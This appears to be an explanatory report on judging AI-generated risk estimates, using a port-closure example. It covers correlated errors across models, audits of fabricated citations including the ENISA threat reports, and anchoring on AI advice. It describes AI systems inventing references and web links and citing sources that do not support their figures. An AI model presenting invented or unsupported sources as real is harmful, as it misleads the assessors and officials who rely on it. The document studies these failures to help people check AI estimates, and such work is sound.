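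Suppose the LLM's hurricane scenario requires five things to happen after the storm: silt blocks the channel, the power fails, the cranes are damaged, the access road floods, and no dredger is available. If each has a 70% chance, every step is more likely than not, but the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If a severe hurricane hits the port once in 20 years, the annual probability of the full scenario is 5% × 17%, or about 0.8%.

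This multiplication is correct if each 70% is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If each 70% is the step's overall chance, the multiplication is correct only if the steps are independent, but a violent storm would make all of them more likely. Suppose half of severe hurricanes are violent enough to give each step a 95% chance, and the other half give each a 45% chance. Each step still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of all five is (0.95⁵ + 0.45⁵)/2, or about 40%. The annual probability rises to 2%, as high as the base rate for long closures from all causes, so the analyst should recheck the figures.

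Dependence between the steps can also lower the chance that all five happen, for example if the storms that bring the most silt rarely damage cranes. If an analyst knows only that each step has an overall chance of 70%, the chance of all five could be anywhere from 0% to 70%.

A hazard can be important even when the full story has a low probability. A hurricane could close the port for a week through silt alone, with the cranes and the road undamaged. The authority should therefore estimate the chance of a long closure after a hurricane, which covers both the full story and the simpler ones.

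### Sorting the list

Estimating likelihood should come last, after an analyst has reduced the list to distinct scenarios and looked for precedents.

1. **Merge duplicates.** Combine scenarios that have the same first event, mechanism and harm. More than a third of the suggestions in the radiotherapy study were duplicates.
2. **Match each scenario to historical cases.** Find the closest recorded incident, read it, and note where it differs.
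3. **Mark scenarios without precedent.** Keep them on the list, but don't let them borrow a frequency from a case that only looks similar.
4. **State the mechanism.** Write down how each step causes the next and which safeguard has to fail. Drop the scenario if nobody can do this.
5. **Estimate likelihood.** Give one estimate to each group of scenarios with the same mechanism, starting from a base rate if there are precedents.

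Software can help with the matching. In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) used small open models to write aviation scenarios, then linked each one to the most similar of 1,993 real incident reports. Even with the best setup, a scenario and its closest report shared on average slightly less than half of their combined factors, such as weather, flight phase and type of aircraft. An analyst would still have to read the report to decide whether it was a real precedent. About 13% of the scenarios from that setup were invalid, for example because they ended in a different outcome from the one requested.

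A second version of the system scores a scenario's plausibility by precedent. The score is the share of the scenario's causes that have occurred with the outcome at least once, plus the same share for pairs of causes, groups of three, and so on. If storms and strikes have each preceded a long port closure, but never together, a scenario that combines them scores 2/2 + 0/1 = 1, out of a possible 2. One precedent counts as much as a hundred, because Mascia and colleagues deliberately separate plausibility from probability. The score can therefore help with steps 2 and 3 but not step 5.

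### Measuring coverage

An assessor can find out what a system misses by testing it on past incidents. The assessor describes the port as it was before each incident, asks the system for a list of hazards, and counts how many of the incidents appear. If the port's files contain 40 serious incidents and the system lists 30 of them, its coverage is 75%. The result depends heavily on what counts as a match, because an entry as broad as "severe weather" would match every hurricane.

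*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) illustrates the problem using company filings rather than LLM lists. It compares the filings with 1,901 AI incidents and counts an incident as covered if the filing disclosed that type of risk, even if the description was inadequate. Matching on the text itself would have counted fewer incidents as covered. A port authority could require the hazard list to include each event's mechanism as well as its type.

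A very long list will also match almost anything, so the test needs to penalise irrelevant hazards. *LITMUS* (2026), a paper on a system that identifies the risks of AI applications, used ChatGPT to write 120 examples in which a given risk did not apply. One example paired the risk of unfair discrimination with a system for changing lanes. Such examples may be easier to reject than the doubtful cases on a real list.

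A hazard can be worth including even if it isn't in the records or on an expert list. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), 22 of 50 AI-written scenarios were linked to hazards outside the reference list, but all 22 were rated correct and useful. Someone therefore has to review unmatched scenarios before counting them as errors.

Past incidents can make the test too easy if they were in the system's training data. An LLM that warns about ammonium nitrate in a port warehouse may be recalling the 2020 Beirut explosion. That warning is still useful, but it is little evidence that the LLM would have thought of the danger in 2019. *LITMUS* removed identifying details from real incidents and had an LLM rewrite each one as an ordinary use of AI in which nothing had yet gone wrong. This makes the incidents harder to recognise, though an unusual combination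 of details could still reveal which incident it was. Mascia and colleagues kept their test reports out of the prompts and the models' extra training, but the reports come from a public NASA database, so the models could have seen them in their original training.

A harder test uses incidents that happened after the model's training data ended, with web search switched off, or near misses from the authority's unpublished files. If the system lists 30 of 40 well-known incidents (75%) but only 8 of 20 unpublished ones (40%), the 40% is the better estimate of how often it would find an incident it hadn't already seen. But with 20 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

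## Does agreement among AI systems count as confirmation?

Agreement among AI systems is weak confirmation, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The port authority has three AI estimates of about 12%, against a base rate of 2% and an expert estimate of 5%. If the three were independent, they would give serious reason to doubt the two lower figures. On current evidence, they should probably count for more than one independent estimate but less than two.

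### Why averaging needs different errors

The average of two forecasts is exactly right if one is six percentage points too high and the other is six points too low, but it is six points too high if both are.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) applies an old identity to LLM forecasts. The squared error of an average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. If three systems give 10%, 12% and 14% for a closure that doesn't happen, their squared errors average 0.0147 and the average forecast has a squared error of 0.0144, so averaging reduces the error by only 0.0003. If they had given 2%, 12% and 22%, the reduction would have been 0.0067. The average forecast is 12% in both cases, so it is equally accurate. The wider spread only increases the expected squared error of a system picked at random.

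If n estimates have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have correlation r, the estimates are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. This standard formula for the effective number of independent sources comes from the variance of an average. If each error has variance σ², the average has variance σ²/n when the errors are independent and σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n when they are correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling.

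| Correlation between errors | Worth of 3 estimates | Worth of 10 estimates | Worth of an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | Unlimited |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If each system typically misses by 6 percentage points, averaging three systems with independent errors reduces the typical error to about 3.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging reduces it only to 5.5 points.

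The formula covers only errors that vary from question to question. If every system is 5 points too high on every question, that bias doesn't affect the correlation, and averaging the estimates doesn't reduce the bias.

### Three models on 568 questions

The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which collected probabilities from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus. All three models are now old, and they answered without a search tool. The questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025, so Spiro could calculate each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini.

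The models may have seen some of the answers in training, so Spiro removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with near certainty. The mean correlation was then 0.78, almost unchanged.

The three models count as about 1.2 independent sources under the formula. Spiro gives about 1.3, but that is the limit as the number of such models grows indefinitely.

### The outcome they all share

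A correlation of 0.77 is less informative than it looks, because all three models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. Suppose 40% of the events on a list happen and nobody can predict which. Two unbiased forecasters each say 40% plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. When an event happens, both are about 0.6 too low, and when it doesn't, both are about 0.4 too high. The outcomes contribute a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the noise adds 0.01, so the errors correlate at 0.24/0.25 = 0.96.

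The formula counts three such forecasters as only 1.03. That is correct if the aim is a better Brier score, because averaging the forecasts can't remove the luck in the outcomes. But a risk assessor usually wants the true probability, and for that purpose the three forecasters should count as three, because their estimates are scattered independently around 40%.

More accurate forecasters also look more alike on this measure. If the noise in the example had a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the correlation would drop to about 0.73.

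A researcher could isolate shared bias by giving individual people the same questions and information at the same time, then correlating their errors in the same way. The shared outcomes would raise the correlations in both groups. If the groups were about equally accurate, any extra correlation among the models would come from something the models share.

Spiro makes a different comparison with people. He cites a 2014 article by Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick for a typical human correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, and concludes that the models' correlation is three to five times as high. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), an earlier draft of that article, covers a different kind of question. Its data are people's estimates of quantities such as temperatures and distances, and economists' forecasts of figures such as corporate profits, not probabilities of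 yes/no events.

The draft's results also suggest higher correlations. Averaging everyone's answers reduced the error, relative to the average individual's, by 37% in the laboratory studies and by 21% among the economists. If a large group's average still has 79% of an individual's error, the correlation is roughly 0.79², or about 0.6. The same calculation gives about 0.4 for the laboratory studies. The "three to five times" figure therefore has little support.

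Spiro's figures can be used to correct for luck. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions. If we treat the crowd's forecasts as the true probabilities, luck accounts for about 0.084 of the models' average covariance of 0.125 (the part of their errors that moves together). The remaining errors have a correlation of about 0.5, which would make the three models worth about 1.5 independent sources. This estimate is rough because the crowd wasn't perfect and some of the answers had probably leaked.

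The models' average errors are the clearest sign of shared bias in the data, clearer than the correlations. On average, the three models' probabilities were too high by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points. Luck can't plausibly explain that over 568 questions, and averaging the models leaves a bias of 11 points. The port authority shouldn't simply subtract 11 points from 12%, because the bias is an average over many kinds of question. But one would expect three models with this bias to give high estimates of whether something will happen.

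### Mistakes on questions with a known answer

Testing models on questions with known answers avoids the problem of luck. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They compared pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong, since two good models will agree on right answers. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

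Some wrong options would tempt people more than others too, so this measure also needs a human comparison. The differences between pairs of models are easier to interpret. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did, even when their makers and architectures differed, which is a problem for an assessor who picks the three best models available. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

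Shared mistakes also make it risky to have one LLM check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated the less accurate ones because it marked their errors as correct whenever it had made the same errors.

Fortuna and Bertalanič studied Fermi estimation, the rough estimation of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. This task is closer to estimating a number of attackers or the damage from an accident. The researchers collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from fifteen open models. They measured each answer's error in powers of ten and split it into the model's average error on that question and the answer's random deviation from that average.

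Almost all of the variation in error came from differences between questions. Errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, so thirty runs were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers. Errors in two answers from different models correlated at 0.59, which makes thirty such answers equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. All the models' estimates tended towards a million, too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, but this tendency explained only about 17% of the question-level error.

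Luck in future events doesn't affect these correlations, but any question whose answer would surprise everyone still does. Mistakes in the answer key could also make the models look alike, though removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed little. The models were small by current standards and had no search tool or extended reasoning, so the exact figures may not apply to the best systems.

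### When a vote loses to its best member

Correlated errors also limit the accuracy of a majority vote. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, and the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

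The 15 models averaged 74.6% accuracy, so voting was much more accurate than picking a model at random. But if the questions had been equally hard and the errors independent, the majority of 15 such models would have been right about 98% of the time. The vote did worse than the best model partly because weaker models can outvote stronger ones.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. With four options per question, 15 random guessers would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues therefore seem too generous in taking the 98.4% figure to mean that the models collectively contain the knowledge needed to answer the questions but a vote can't recover it.

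Relying on the best model is harder in practice, because the researchers here identified it from the same questions they used to score it. Mannes and colleagues describe an economist who was the most accurate of a panel of about 50 in late 2005, then ranked 34th on growth and 32nd on inflation in the next half-year. They found it safer to average a few forecasters with good records. Averaging the forecasts of the three economists who had done best in the previous period gave 25% less error than a typical individual forecast, compared with 21% less for averaging the whole panel.

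### Where the agreement comes from

Running one model many times averages out its random variation but leaves most of its usual mistakes, even when each run has a different persona.

Developers train their models on much of the same public internet text. If trade magazines mostly cover dramatic port closures, every model may learn that closures are common. Spiro also suggests that similar architectures and similar fine-tuning on human ratings could make models err alike, but his study can't separate these causes.

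AI systems may agree because their searches returned the same evidence. If three systems all found an article claiming that one port in eight closes every year, they would agree on about 12% even if their models had nothing else in common. Aitchison and colleagues collected search results in advance and built fixed prompts from them, so some of the similarity they found between models could come from shared evidence. Systems that see the same market price may also move their estimates towards it.

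An analyst can test for this by asking each system for an estimate with search switched off, then asking again after giving each one different documents. If the estimates agree only when all three systems have read the article, the authority has one source, the article, and should check it.

Sound evidence can produce agreement too. Three systems that find the record of 6 closures in 300 port-years should all give an estimate of about 2%. That estimate would probably be close to the truth, but the authority would still have only one record supporting it.

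The problem is older than LLMs. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) examined models that research groups had built to forecast COVID-19 cases. The average correlation between the models' errors was about 0.60, and many models fell into families with much higher correlations. Most of the models used the same data on cases, hospital admissions and deaths. The combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was only 1% more accurate than the best single model, though it was far more accurate than the typical one.

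### Discussion among models

Letting models discuss a question may improve their forecasts slightly if the models are different. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), groups of three models forecast 202 Metaculus questions. Each model then received all three forecasts, with the reasons for them, and revised its own. The researchers compared the groups' median forecasts before and after revision using log loss, which penalizes a forecast more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

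| Group | Information | Change in log loss (negative is better) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same for all | −0.020 (about 4%) | 0.017 |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Different for each | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | +0.008 | 0.72 |

The one significant result is fragile because Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without adjusting for their number. A common adjustment would require a p-value below 0.0125. The study also can't show whether discussion helps models pool what they know, because giving them more information didn't make their first forecasts significantly more accurate.

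Discussion reliably makes models agree. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, copies of the same model read one another's answers and revised their own over two rounds. The spread of answers within a team of five fell by 93%, but the error they shared on each question barely changed. The final estimates were 2.1% more accurate than a single answer. In a second set of tests, models that revised their answers without seeing any others' answers improved at least as much.

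An assessor should therefore look at the first-round answers, as Lorenz and Fritz recommend. If two systems give 12% and a third gives 2%, at least one is badly wrong, and the authority has a reason to find out why.

### What adds independence

Combining different models improves forecasts a little. Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best mix took two forecasts from a model the company had specially trained and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other large models. Leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The score fell by less than 0.1 points without GPT-5 or Gemini, because the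 remaining models could replace either one.

The researchers chose the best mix using the same questions they scored it on, and they give no confidence intervals, so the 1.7 points may be partly luck. In the Fermi study, combining five similarly accurate models reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of one model, but none of 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

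Different evidence is likely to add more than agreement from another AI system. The port's dredging logs and repair records may never have been on the internet, in which case an estimate based on them can't repeat a mistake that the models learned there. Dudley and Eisenberg recommend something similar for epidemics, where a model that uses wastewater or travel data can add more than another good model of case counts.

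A different method can help confirm an LLM's estimate even if it uses some of the same evidence. An engineer could simulate how much silt a storm would leave in the channel and how long the available dredgers would take to clear it. The simulation could be wrong, but probably not for the same reasons as an LLM that has read about port closures. If an LLM wrote the simulation and chose all its inputs, the two estimates would lose much of their independence.

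Human estimates add most when people make them separately. The port's engineers should write down their numbers before they see the AI estimates and without consulting a chatbot. The person asking shouldn't reveal a number either. In the Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll suggests saying that you have an answer in mind but want to hear the other person's first. Even then, people's estimates won't be fully independent if they read the same trade magazines as each other or magazines that the models were trained on.

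At a correlation of 0.77, the authority's three AI estimates are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and seven more AI systems would raise that only to 1.3. If the authority instead adds one engineer's estimate that is equally accurate and fully independent, a plain average of all four is worth only about 1.9 independent estimates, because the AI estimates still get three-quarters of the weight. Averaging the three AI estimates first, then averaging the result with the engineer's estimate, raises that to about 2.2.

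## Are the sources behind an AI estimate real, and do they support it?

When a current AI system searches the web, most of the sources it cites are real, but a few per cent may not be. Models without search invent far more. The large audits of AI citations have not measured how often a real source supports the number attached to it. An assessor can find most invented references by trying to open them, but has to read a source to learn whether it supports an estimate.

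### How references go wrong

Suppose an AI system estimates a 12% chance that the port will close in a given year and lists sources for that estimate. The list could be faulty in four ways.

| Fault | Invented example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | An article with a plausible title, credited to two real researchers who never wrote it | A search for the title |
| Its details are wrong | A real report with the wrong year and a dead web address | A search for the title, then a comparison of the details |
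| It does not support the claim | A survey of closures of one day or more, cited for closures of more than seven days | Reading the survey |
| The selection is skewed | Five accurate reports on ports that hurricanes closed, and none on ports that stayed open | A search for records that cover every port |

An LLM writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. A famous paper's title and authors appear together so often in the LLM's training data that it can usually reproduce them. On an obscure subject it may have seen few papers or none, but it has still learned the form of a reference and can fill it in with a likely author, title and journal. The result is a fabricated citation, a reference to a work that does not exist.

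Wrong details can arise in the same way, when the model reproduces a real title and then guesses the year. Editing can also introduce them. A model that polishes a paragraph writes all of it out again, including any web addresses, and one changed character is enough to break a link.

Unsupported claims have other causes. A model may write a sentence based on general patterns in its training data and then cite a source on the same topic, or it may condense a long report and omit an important qualification. Skewed selections come partly from the training data, in which much-discussed works and dramatic events appear more often. For example, the comparable ports had 294 port-years without a long closure, and there are probably no articles about those years.

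Web search makes a model less likely to invent web addresses because it can copy real ones from the results. Search does less to prevent unsupported claims because the model still has to interpret each page, sometimes from only a short extract or the abstract of a paywalled article. A page on the right subject can look like a good citation even if it doesn't contain the number cited.

### Models without search

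In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references GPT-3.5 gave them were fabricated, as were 18% of GPT-4's. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports a much larger audit, run in March 2026. Naser asked ten models that can answer without a search tool for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, then checked the 69,557 results against three scholarly databases. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and was 48.8% for the older Claude Haiku 3.5.

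These rates are probably too high. Naser's program scored each reference from 0 to 100 on how well its title, authors and year matched a database record, and the rates count every reference scoring below 80 as fabricated. He had another model look up a sample on the web, and it found that 71 of 75 references scoring between 65 and 79 were real, as were 8 of 75 with lower scores. The ten models tested also included several small, cheap ones, which may do worse than the same companies' best models.

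Fabrication rates vary with the type of source requested, and this variation matters more to a risk assessor than the exact rates. All ten models fabricated a larger share of references when Naser asked for "recent and influential" works than when he asked for "seminal and foundational" ones, by 12 to 24 percentage points. He also cites a study in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar disorders, and another in which the rate exceeded 80% for prompts about lower-income countries. Someone who asks for recent evidence on a small port in a poor country should expect fabricated references.

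When Naser asked the models about the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained any. He concludes that asking for references causes models to fabricate them. This is probably right, but leaving out the request doesn't make the answer more reliable. A model that gives an estimate of 12% without a source may have no better basis for it than one that invents a source.

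Agreement between models is a better check on whether a source exists than on whether a probability is accurate. When at least three models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time, presumably because models seldom invent the same title. The method favours famous works, though, and would exclude an obscure source such as a port's dredging survey. The median confirmed reference had been cited between 359 and 1,133 times, depending on the model.

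### Models with search

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web links given as sources by eight LLMs with web search and two research agents, which carry out many searches and write a long report. If a link didn't open, the researchers looked for a copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They counted the link as fabricated if the archive had no copy, so a page that had existed but was never archived would also count.

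Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links didn't open, and 3% to 13% didn't open and had no archived copy. Those rates are lower than most of Naser's, which fits the idea that search helps, but the two audits used different models, questions and tests.

Overall, the research agents fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the LLMs with search. The agents' rate was high mainly because of Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied nearly three-quarters of their links and fabricated 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. A long list of sources doesn't show that the research was careful. Google's agent gave about 113 links per question, so a typical report from it would contain about 15 addresses that probably never existed.

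Automatic checking removes most dead links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each link, and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. The companies behind these models have since released newer ones, which may produce fewer dead links even without the tool.

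A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Neither audit tested for this, so a system with 0.1% dead links could have any rate of unsupported claims.

### Fabricated references in published research

An AI system may also cite a real paper whose own references are fabricated. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint archives, which hold papers posted before peer review, and from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles.

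Some references had no match before LLMs existed, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers used that earlier rate as a baseline and attributed only the excess to LLMs. If 1.0% of references had no match before and 1.4% have no match now, the method attributes an estimated 0.4% of references to LLMs. It estimates the total but doesn't show which references are fabricated.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in the biology archive bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) and 1.91% in the social-science archive SSRN. The researchers estimate 146,932 fabricated citations for the whole of 2025, but they projected the last four months, so the figure is less exact than it looks. The rates are far below those in Naser's audit, as one would expect if people still find most references themselves and remove some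 of the bad ones.

Moderators and journals don't remove enough fabricated citations. An estimated 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. In a set of bioRxiv preprints that journals later published, 85.3% of the fabricated citations were still in the published version. The fabrications were spread thinly over many papers rather than concentrated in a few, so finding that most of a paper's references are sound is little evidence that the rest are.

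The audit also found that when a fabricated citation named a real researcher, that person had on average 68.8% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers tended to be by prominent authors too. The auditors suspect that LLMs recommended many of these references, though they can't tell which.

### The ENISA threat reports

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published two reports with faulty references in October and November 2025. One was its yearly threat survey, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025). It analyses 4,875 incidents to show who attacks European organisations, how, and in which sectors, so organisations can use it as a starting point for their own risk assessments.

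Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, grew suspicious of the EU cyber agency's reports because many passages seemed inconclusive. They clicked the source links and found that many didn't work. In one report, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which relays a Der Spiegel story. A post by hatr, a journalist who interviewed one of the researchers, identifies the report with about 5% dead links as the Threat Landscape.

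Websites move their pages, so a dead link alone doesn't prove that anyone made it up. One address gave stronger evidence. It supposedly led to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group and contained the name APT29, but Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard. ENISA hadn't checked the links, which Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, said would have taken only one click.

ENISA admitted "deficiencies" and took responsibility. It blamed human error and said it had used AI only for "minor editorial revisions". osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports*, which also retells the Spiegel story, adds that ENISA attributed the faulty links to accidental changes during editing and said the content was still valid.

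That explanation is possible, since a model can garble a web address while rewriting a paragraph. The sources would then exist, and only their details would be wrong. heise online, however, calls the sources fabricated. Readers had little chance of finding out, because most of the footnotes in the Threat Landscape give only a web address, with no author or title to search for if the address is wrong. It therefore helps to ask an AI system for each source's author, title and date as well as the link.

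ENISA may also be right that most of the content is still valid. Many of the report's main percentages come from its own collection of incidents, so broken footnotes don't affect them. But much of its information about particular groups and methods comes from outside sources, and readers can't check those claims without working references.

The report's change log lists "References edited" for both December 2025 and January 2026, with no reason given. In April, ENISA (2026) adopted an AI policy that requires people to verify the references and footnotes in every public report. Staff must also acknowledge any use of AI and, where possible, keep the prompts. The rules are sensible, and the first would probably have prevented the embarrassment.

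South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated, according to *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, an article from CISAC, a Stanford University research centre. The article also lists a 2025 White House health report among official documents that relied partly on nonexistent research.

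### How many references to check

If a share p of the references is bad, a random check of n of them finds at least one bad one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the ENISA report, 26 of 492 footnotes were bad, so p was 5.3%. A random check of 20 footnotes would have found at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.947²⁰, or about 66%. A 95% chance would have required checking about 55.

| Share of bad references | Chance that a check of 20 finds one | Number to check for a 95% chance |
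|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 5.3% (ENISA report) | 66% | About 55 |
| 11.4% (lowest rate in Naser's audit) | 91% | 25 |
| 56.8% (highest rate in Naser's audit) | Nearly 100% | 4 |

The formula slightly understates the chance for a short list, because a checker doesn't draw the same reference twice. A check of 20 of South Africa's 67 citations would have had about an 89% chance of finding at least one of the six.

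Checking a small sample of references is a good way to catch a list that nobody has checked, and a single fabricated reference is reason enough to check all the others. A clean sample is much weaker evidence that the whole list is sound. If all 20 references in a sample are fine, up to about 14% of the whole list could still be bad (at 95% confidence).

Checking for dead links seldom requires sampling. Opening all 492 footnotes at half a minute each would take about four hours, and software could do most of it faster. Reading each source to see whether it supports the text would take 123 hours at 15 minutes each, so sampling makes sense for that check.

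Reviewers should check the references that the estimate depends on, as well as a random sample. If the 12% estimate depends on one survey among 492 sources, a random sample of 20 has a 4% chance of including it.

### Tracing a figure to its source

The corrected Threat Landscape includes a claim that goes further than its source. According to its executive summary, AI-supported phishing reportedly made up "more than 80 percent of observed social engineering activity worldwide" by early 2025. Social engineering means tricking people into giving access or information, and it includes phone calls and fake job offers as well as emails.

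In the later chapter on trends, Boutemeur and colleagues make the narrower claim that over 80% of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 reportedly used AI to some extent. The footnote cites a report by KnowBe4, a security company, which found "some use of AI" in 82.6% of the phishing emails it analysed. The data came from the company's own email-security product and covered 15 September 2024 to 14 February 2025.

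The number and its source are real, but the summary turned a finding about emails in one company's data into a claim about social engineering worldwide. A link checker would not catch this error. There is no evidence that an AI tool caused it, since people often overstate findings in summaries. An AI system that reads only the summary will repeat the broader claim and cite a respected agency for it.

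The difference could change an estimate. Suppose an analyst assumes that AI doubles the success rate of the attacks that use it. If 80% of attacks use AI, the overall success rate rises by 80%. But "some use of AI" might include an email in which AI only corrected the spelling. If AI made only 20% of the attacks more convincing, the same doubling would raise the overall rate by 20%.

To trace a number, an assessor opens the cited work and looks for it there. If that work took the number from elsewhere, the assessor follows the references back to the original source. Asking the AI system for the exact passage and page saves time, but models sometimes invent quotations too, so the assessor should search the document for the quoted words. If the number can't be found, the assessor should treat it as unsourced, though it might still be right.

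Even if a source contains the number, its definition, population and date have to match the question. Suppose all three AI systems took their 12% from the same article, which cites a survey in which 12 of 96 ports reported a closure. The analyst opens the survey and finds that it counted any closure of 24 hours or more, included only ports on one hurricane-prone coast, and covered a single year with an unusual number of storms. A table in the survey shows that only two of the closures lasted longer than seven days.

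Even on an exposed coast in a bad year, the rate was two in 96, or about 2%. The 12% was accurate, but for a different question, and all three AI estimates need the same correction.

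## How do AI estimates change the judgement of people who see them?

People who see an AI estimate typically move their own estimate between a third and two-thirds of the way towards it. This usually makes their answers more accurate, but they also follow some bad advice. LLMs can also shift their answers towards a number or opinion in the user's question, so an assessor who mentions a guess may mistake the LLM's agreement for independent support.

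### Anchoring and reasonable updating

In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They had to say whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Psychologists use the term anchoring for this tendency of judgements to shift towards a number seen earlier.

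Moving towards a random number is a mistake because it has no bearing on UN membership, but moving towards an AI estimate can be correct because the system may have found evidence that the person hasn't seen. Suppose a port engineer puts the annual chance of a long closure at 3%, sees an AI estimate of 12%, and settles on 7.5%. If the system had found relevant closure records that the engineer hadn't seen, moving up was sensible. If the 12% came from a survey that counted one-day closures, the engineer's original estimate was closer to the truth. The move to 7.5% also raises the expected loss from $1.5 million to $3.75 million a year, which is enough to justify the second access channel at $3 million.

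Researchers measure such moves by the weight on advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the person moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The engineer's weight is (7.5 − 3)/(12 − 3) = 0.5. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate and unstable when the two are close.

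A weight of 0.5 may be too high or too low, depending on how accurate the adviser is. Suppose the engineer's typical error, a, is 6 percentage points and the adviser's is b. If their errors are independent and neither set of estimates is consistently too high or too low, a final estimate that gives the advice a weight of w has a typical error of √((1 − w)²a² + w²b²). This error is smallest when w = a²/(a² + b²).

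| Adviser's typical error | Final error at weight 0 | At weight 0.3 | At weight 0.5 | At weight 0.8 | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 6.0 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 6 points | 6.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 12 points | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 0.2 |

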